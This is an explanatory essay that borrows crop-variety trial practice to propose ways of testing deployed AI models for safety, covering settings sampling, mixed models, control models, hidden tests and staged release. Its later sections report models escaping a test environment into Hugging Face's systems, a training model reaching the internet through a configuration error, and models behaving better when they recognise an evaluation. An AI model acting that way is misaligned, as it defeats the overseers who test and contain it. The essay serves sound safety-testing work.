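The United States has no mandatory performance test for ordinary field crop varieties. Federal law requires truthful seed labels, and a breeder who wants exclusive rights has to show that a variety is new, distinct, uniform and stable, but not that it yields well. State universities run voluntary trials, and companies decide which varieties to enter. Both good and poor varieties can therefore reach American farmers sooner than they would under mandatory testing. Comparing yield growth in the two systems wouldn't show which is better, because the climates, crops and seed markets also differ.

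### What the law asks of vision tools

The closest equivalent to variety testing applies to governments. Under the European Union's 2021 rules for farm payments, each member country must use satellite images, or data at least as good, to monitor farming on land for which farmers claim subsidies. It must also assess the quality of its monitoring every year by a common EU method, report the results by 15 February and correct any deficiencies.

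A yearly assessment suits these systems because crops can look different on the same date from one year to the next, as the warm Swiss winter of 2024 showed. But the report comes after the season, when countries may already have paid many farmers, so it can more easily improve the next year's monitoring than prevent mistakes in the current year. Because each country assesses its own system, the assessment has some of the same weakness as a trial in which a breeder grows its own variety.

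EU law on farm machines deals mostly with preventing injuries. The new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will require an autonomous machine that works outside a fenced area to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that create a risk. A supervisor will also need to be able to stop it remotely. An outside body will have to assess some safety functions based on machine learning.

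The regulation requires machines that apply pesticides to deposit the product on the target area and limit losses elsewhere. The manufacturer must test each type of machine or have it tested. The regulation does not specify what share of weeds a camera has to recognize, or in how many fields and seasons. The international standard for boom sprayers, ISO 16119, covers matters such as leaks and even distribution across the boom, so a sprayer could do well on these and still mistake a weed for the crop.

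The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include AI safety components in products that need outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must use data suited to the places where the system will work, state its accuracy in the instructions and monitor it after sale. As adopted in 2024, the act applies these duties to AI in products from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay them by up to a year. The rules could cover a camera that stops a driverless machine before it hits someone, but generally not a camera that chooses which plants to spray or an app that names a leaf disease.

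### What the errors cost

Companies and developers often publish figures that leave out the most expensive errors. For example, the herbicide saving that John Deere reports doesn't account for weeds the sprayer missed. Suppose herbicide for a whole field costs $40 per hectare, the cameras save half of that, and the crop is worth $1,500 per hectare. If missed weeds reduced the yield by 1.3%, the loss would cancel the saving. The surviving weeds would also shed seed for the next year.

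An independent tester could alternate strips where cameras control the sprayer with strips sprayed in full, then count the surviving weeds and weigh the crop. The fully sprayed strips would serve the same purpose as control varieties. The tester would need to repeat this in several fields and years.

The relative costs also determine how likely a weed must be before a sprayer should treat a spot. If the herbicide for one spot costs s and a surviving weed costs m, spraying is worthwhile when the probability of a weed is greater than s/m. If s is 1 cent and m is 10 cents, the sprayer should treat any spot with more than a 10% chance of a weed. For a herbicide-resistant species whose survival costs 50 cents, the threshold falls to 2%, provided the herbicide still kills it. This rule works only if the sprayer's probabilities are accurate in the new field.

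For disease apps, a single accuracy figure hides even larger differences. Suppose a treatment costs $30 and an untreated disease destroys $300 of crop:

| Error | Cost |
|---|---|
| The app calls a healthy crop diseased | $30 |
| The app calls a diseased crop healthy | $300 |
| The app names the wrong disease, and the treatment fails | $330 |

An app that makes 16 errors in 100 diagnoses would cost farmers $480 if all the errors were false alarms and $5,280 if all led to the wrong treatment. The cacao app's own developers reported that it disagreed with expert technicians about that often, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show which kinds of error it made. A fuller test would also record what farmers would have diagnosed without the app, since an imperfect tool can still be an improvement for a farmer with no agronomist nearby.

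Different errors in subsidy monitoring harm different people. If the system misses a breach, taxpayers pay for it, but if it flags a farmer who followed the rules, the farmer may lose money or be paid late. In a country with a million compliant fields, a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 10,000 of them. Agencies can ask farmers for location-tagged photographs before refusing payment, so many farmers who would have been wrongly refused face extra work and delay instead.

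| | New winter wheat in Britain | Weed detector or disease app |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | breeders, institutes and contractors, under official supervision | the developer, or anyone else who chooses to |
| Where | 17 sites for the 2027 harvest | no required places |
| For how long | at least two years | no minimum |
| Against what control | five control varieties, and the varieties already listed | none required |
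| Does testing continue? | yes for recommended varieties, but not as a condition of staying listed | only if the developer or a user chooses |

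## Which trial practices could improve the safety testing of deployed AI models?

Like companies that sell weed detectors, companies that release chatbots and other general AI models can test their products in only a few of the situations where people will use them. Some of the breeders' practices may help these companies test for safety before and after release.

### A model as a variety

The comparison treats a model as a variety and a deployment setting as an environment. A deployment setting is one combination of users, task, place and period, such as nurses in a Madrid hospital using a model to summarize patients' notes in 2027. A tester could then break down a model's safety score in the way that breeders break down a yield:

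safety score = mean + setting + model + model×setting + chance

The setting effect accounts for some settings being hard for every model. The model×setting interaction is the equivalent of genotype-by-environment interaction (G×E) in plant breeding. If it is large enough, the model that is safest on average may not be the safest in a hospital.

Published sources support parts of this comparison. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that companies mostly test models in controlled environments, which can't reproduce the conditions of real use. NIST also recommends a family of statistical models that breeders rely on. Its summary of that work, *New Report*, mentions that other fields have long used these statistical models but doesn't name plant breeding. The comparison between an AI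 model and a crop variety, like most of the lessons drawn from it, is inferred from the similar structure of the two problems, so the evidence that breeders' practices would make AI models safer is indirect.

### Count settings as well as prompts

Suppose a company tests a model in 20 randomly chosen settings, with 1,000 prompts (instructions to the model) in each, and finds no failures. If a share p of all settings would show a failure in such a test, the chance that none of the 20 does is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is 13.9%. So even with 20,000 safe responses, the company can be 95% confident only that no more than about 14% of settings would show a failure.

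| Settings tested, with no failures | Share of all settings that could still fail (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Extra prompts in the same settings reveal rarer failures. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. For failures that rare, the 20-setting test gives a limit of about 22% instead of 14%. With 3,000 prompts per setting, the chance of missing the failure drops to 5% and the limit to just under 15%. Adding more prompts would barely lower the limit further, so the company should spend the rest of its budget on new settings.

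Nobody has a complete list of settings to sample from. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study of AI companies, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless the businesses that build on those models monitor use and share what they learn. Contracts and privacy law can prevent those businesses from sharing it. A company that picks 20 convenient settings can't claim the 14% limit, because the calculation assumes a random sample.

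Breeders also work with imperfect samples, since research stations tend to be on good land. A developer can at least draw test settings from records of how people used its previous model. OpenAI does something similar before employees can use a new model in their ordinary work. It replays records of internal coding sessions to measure how the model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Those records cover only one kind of work at one company, and past records of any kind leave out uses that people haven't thought of yet.

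Organizations that deploy a model are often better placed than its developer to sample the settings where it will be used. A hospital group, for example, knows which wards will use the model and for what, so it can draw a random sample of those wards. Where random sampling is impossible, testers can still report the number of settings alongside the number of prompts, so that readers don't mistake 20,000 prompts for 20,000 independent trials.

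### Model where the variation comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things a benchmark score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions they might have come from.

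A model might get 80 of 100 questions right and give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy, which covers only those questions, is exactly 80%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, its generalized accuracy, which covers the whole pool, is estimated at 80% with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A breeder likewise chooses between measuring a variety's merit in the trial fields and estimating it for all the farms in a region.

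Keller and colleagues analyzed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy, which estimates performance on new questions, than for accuracy on the benchmark questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer choosing a model for new questions shouldn't rely on a ranking based only on the benchmark's questions.

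To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models. Breeders use ordinary linear mixed models for yields, and the generalized kind also handles outcomes that are either right or wrong. A simple version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. p is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is 2 units higher. The method treats the questions as a random sample, much as breeders treat trial environments. In NIST's test, it gave narrower margins than simple averages did, but it depends on more assumptions about the data.

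The statistical models can also separate two sources of variation that an average hides: differences between repeated attempts at the same question and differences between questions. The tested language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on repeated attempts were more consistent for the table problems, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another than from one argument to another.

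Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that if an AI system always fails on the same tasks, a developer can identify them and take precautions, which isn't possible if it fails on different tasks each time. An average failure rate of 17% could come from either pattern.

GPQA-Diamond's question writers rated the difficulty of their questions, but those ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. Testers may be equally bad at guessing which deployment settings will cause trouble, which is one more reason to pick at least some settings at random.

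Safety test results often vary between repeated attempts at a question, between questions within a topic, and between topics within a broader field. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework that handles all three levels of variation, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Running a single task with an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out work, can cost hundreds of dollars, so testers may have fewer than 20 results. The framework makes better use of these results through partial pooling, in which each group's estimate also draws on results from similar groups.

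Suppose a model fails 10% of tests on average across settings, but 4 of 10 tests in one setting. If the evidence from the other settings counts as 20 tests with 2 failures, the pooled estimate for that setting is (4 + 2)/(10 + 20), or 20%. With 40 failures in 100 tests, the estimate would be 42/120, or 35%, because the setting's own results carry more weight. Breeders similarly shrink a variety's estimated lead after a small trial.

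Pooling can understate danger in a safety test, a problem that doesn't arise when a breeder ranks varieties. If the setting really is dangerous, the 20% estimate makes it look half as bad as the raw result does. Testers should therefore publish the raw failures too, and run more tests in any setting that looks unusual.

Luettgau and colleagues also criticize the use of fixed safety thresholds without a margin of error. In their example, a model scores 82% when the company requires 80%. With 100 independent tests, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points, so the model's true score could easily be below 80%. The company would need about 1,400 tests to reduce the margin to 2 points.

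None of this answers the basic objection that benchmark questions are not deployment settings. NIST's generalized accuracy covers questions similar to those in the benchmark, so a precise estimate for science questions is little evidence of how a model will treat a distressed patient. Partial pooling also can't supply evidence about a setting that no test resembles.

But the same statistics would work with better data. If testers ran several models in the same 30 settings, with several prompts and repeated attempts in each, they could estimate the variance due to settings and to the interaction between model and setting. They could then calculate, as breeders do, whether to spend their next dollar on more settings or more prompts. After a pilot of another evaluation program, ARIA, NIST is working on ways to measure robustness across a wider range of contexts.

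### Report the spread and the worst setting

Suppose a company tests two models in ten settings. Model A gives a safe response 97% of the time in every setting. Model B does so 99.5% of the time in nine settings and 75% of the time in the tenth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, mean of ten settings | 97.0% | 97.05% |
| Safe responses in the tenth setting | 97.0% | 75.0% |
| Unsafe responses per 1,000 in each of the other nine | 30 | 5 |
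| Unsafe responses per 1,000 in the tenth | 30 | 250 |

B is very slightly safer on average, but it gives eight times as many unsafe responses as A in the tenth setting and only a sixth as many in the others. If the company can keep B out of the tenth setting, B is clearly the better choice, as when a breeder recommends a variety everywhere except on acid soil. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much harm those 250 responses would do.

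Weighting each setting by its share of use can hide the problem further. If the tenth setting accounts for 1% of use, B's overall score rises to 99.3%, although a third of its unsafe responses come from that setting.

Failures also differ in severity. Princeton University's comment notes that an ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish an agent that returns a result in the wrong format from one that deletes a company's database. It recommends that testers report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity along with the average. The recommendation draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which the researchers gave each model every task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between models released in early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure, improved only marginally. The study used few benchmarks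 and no models released in 2026, so the gap may have changed.

Judging a model by its worst setting can mislead, because the worst result in a large test is partly due to chance. Suppose a model responds safely to 97% of prompts in each of 50 settings, and a tester runs 100 prompts per setting. There is about an 80% chance that the model will fail seven or more times in at least one setting, where it will appear no more than 93% safe. A company that used this measure would therefore tend to penalize the models it had tested in the most settings.

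The company needs to test the worst settings again with new prompts to tell a weakness of the model from an unlucky sample. A setting that had seven failures by chance will probably have about three the next time, while one like B's tenth setting will again have about 25.

### Controls, hidden questions and outside testers

AI testers could borrow the idea of control varieties by running an unchanged older model in every round of testing. If a new model has half as many failures as last year's model had, but the control's failures have also halved, the test has probably become easier.

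The control has to stay the same, so a model that the tester has downloaded would be a safer choice than one hosted by a company, which the company can change or withdraw. A downloaded model would also be more stable than a wheat variety, whose disease resistance can fail when a fungus evolves. The tester would also need to keep the scoring method constant, especially if another AI model judges the answers.

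A high score on a public benchmark may reflect memory, because the huge collections of text that developers use to train models may include the benchmark's questions. Hidden test data prevent this problem. In July, NIST (2026) began Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that tests models on data their developers can't see. Developers can volunteer their models, and NIST scores all of them on the same data with the same measures. Outside researchers can also contribute new datasets, and in return NIST tests leading models on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

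So far the program shows that a public agency can organize this kind of test, but it doesn't cover most safety problems. It starts with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST itself warns that a small number of datasets can't predict how a model will perform in all its real uses.

Hidden test data also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a hidden test of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 82.4% by luck, and the developer can publish that score. The gain would be smaller for similar versions, which tend to miss the same questions, but each result would also give the developer some information about the test. The organizers of the wheat-head competitions had a similar problem when entrants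 could check their scores repeatedly.

Limiting the number of submissions reduces this effect, and replacing the questions each year removes most of it. Breeders get new conditions every spring without effort, but AI testers have to pay someone to write new questions. They also have to keep the questions secret, which is difficult if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every question.

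Outside testing depends on access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as "embedded assessors". According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate whether the company's models behave as intended (alignment), along with its safeguards and monitoring systems.

Some safety researchers think the program is too restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved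 in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. How serious the restrictions are depends on what the assessors want to find out. Assessors counting a model's unsafe responses need the model, enough computing time and the right to publish the result, while those investigating whether the company ignored a warning need to talk to people it might prefer them not to meet.

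In the British wheat trials, breeders grow some of the trials themselves, but a separate institute designs them and analyzes the data. For the simpler task, an AI company could likewise run tests on its own computers while an outside body chose the settings, kept the questions secret until the day of the test and calculated the results. The company could still submit a different version from the one it sells. British officials check that trial seed is the right variety, and an AI tester would need a similar way to confirm which model it had tested.

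### Release in stages, then keep testing

Like breeders, who test new lines in stages, OpenAI now moves its most capable models through three stages: research, employee use and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safeguards at each stage. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

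Researchers first train and test the model without live internet access. Before employees can use it more freely, the company checks whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, the company runs more tests, reviews alerts from employees' use and has outsiders test its most capable models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has delayed some models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards.

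Releasing a model in stages limits how many people a bad model can affect, but success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. OpenAI's employees know a lot about AI and mostly use it for the company's work, so a model that behaves well with them may still give dangerous advice to a teenager. Testing with employees is like a breeder testing a variety for longer at one station. Releasing the model to a few different groups of outside users after that, such as a school, a clinic and a small business, would test it in settings that employees can't provide.

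OpenAI's reviews also leave the company to decide whether its own model meets the standard, whereas a government committee makes that decision in an official wheat variety trial.

Unlike a wheat variety, an AI model can cause harm while it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI's monitoring system now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. Both safeguards depend on the monitors or staff detecting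 the problem.

After an AI model is released, its users and tasks change, much as weather and disease change for a crop variety. Rao and colleagues recommend that companies monitor deployed models to check that they still work as expected. Their report draws on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how much harm monitoring prevents.

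A yearly retest would be a natural minimum, since a deployment setting includes a time period. But a year may be too long. According to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues cite, models, tools and uses change so quickly that a standard written today may be inadequate within a year. Rao and colleagues list the right frequency of monitoring as an open question.

A company could instead retest whenever something important changes, such as the model version, the tools it can use or the group of people it serves. The yearly test would then catch gradual changes that nobody had noticed. Between tests, the company could check a random sample of real interactions. It would need about 800 independent interactions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe responses from 1% to 2%, and more if many came from the same few customers.

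Someone has to judge those 800 interactions, and Rao and colleagues report that companies struggle to expand human monitoring as fast as they add users. AI models can judge some of the interactions, but people need to recheck a random sample of those the models judge safe. The company also needs users' permission or some way to protect their privacy, particularly in settings like therapy, where failures may matter most.

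### Where the comparison breaks down

Breeders can roughly describe the target population of environments for a winter wheat variety because it is meant for farms that grow winter wheat. A general-purpose AI model has no agreed target population. People use the same model to write software, plan holidays and ask about chest pain, and how to weight these uses isn't obvious.

The choice of weights can change which model is safer. Suppose 80% of prompts are about programming and 20% are about health. Model C fails on 3% of programming prompts and 1% of health prompts, while model D fails on 1% of programming prompts and 3% of health prompts. Weighted by use, C fails 2.6% of the time and D fails 1.4% of the time. If a health failure counts as much as ten programming failures, C scores 4.4 and D scores 6.8, where lower is better, so C is safer. More testing can't settle which weights to use, because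 that disagreement is about values. The comparison with breeding therefore works best for an organization with a defined use, such as the hospital group, which can choose its own weights.

A listed variety stays the same from year to year, but a developer can replace a model overnight or change its instructions, tools or safety filters. Results from the old version are then useful in the way that results from a close relative of a new wheat line are, but nobody can measure how closely two model versions are related as reliably as breeders can with DNA markers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says that structured arguments for a model's safety are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

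People also attack AI models deliberately. Testers can use a random sample of ordinary prompts to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, but an attacker searches for the prompts that cause one. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the successful prompt with thousands of others. AI companies pay people to attack their models before release, much as pathologists infect wheat trials with rust, although human attackers, unlike a fungus, can read about a model's weaknesses and plan how to exploit them.

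Averages over trials suit breeders because a farmer usually loses only a limited amount of grain in one bad field. With AI models, a single failure, such as help with a biological weapon, could do more harm than all the others together. Tests can't easily rule out such a failure if it is rare. To show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in a million prompts, a company would need about 3 million independent tests without one. At that rate, a model that answered 100 million prompts a day could still fail 100 times a day. For such harms, companies have to rely more on limiting what a model can do and on stopping it quickly than on estimating how often it fails.

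Unlike wheat, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. This problem affects every practice borrowed from breeding, because adding settings doesn't average out an error that occurs in all of them. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time in real use but only 0.2% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, the measured rate will be 0.38%, about a fifth of the real one, whether the company uses 20 settings or 2,000.

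Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *igor ivanov's shortform* quotes a safety report by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers inhibited an internal signal that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved moderately more. Interfering with a model's internal signals could cause misbehavior by itself, but random changes had much smaller effects, which suggests that the awareness had been making the model look better than it was. Inhibiting other signals also had little effect, so testers can't assume that suppressing any one signal removes the problem.

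Testers can also make tests more realistic by replaying real work. A replay should be harder for a model to recognize as a test than an invented emergency, though the model may still detect details that don't fit, such as an old date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment, because each method has shortcomings. Monitoring real use can reveal behavior that a model doesn't show in tests, but only after the behavior has reached a user.
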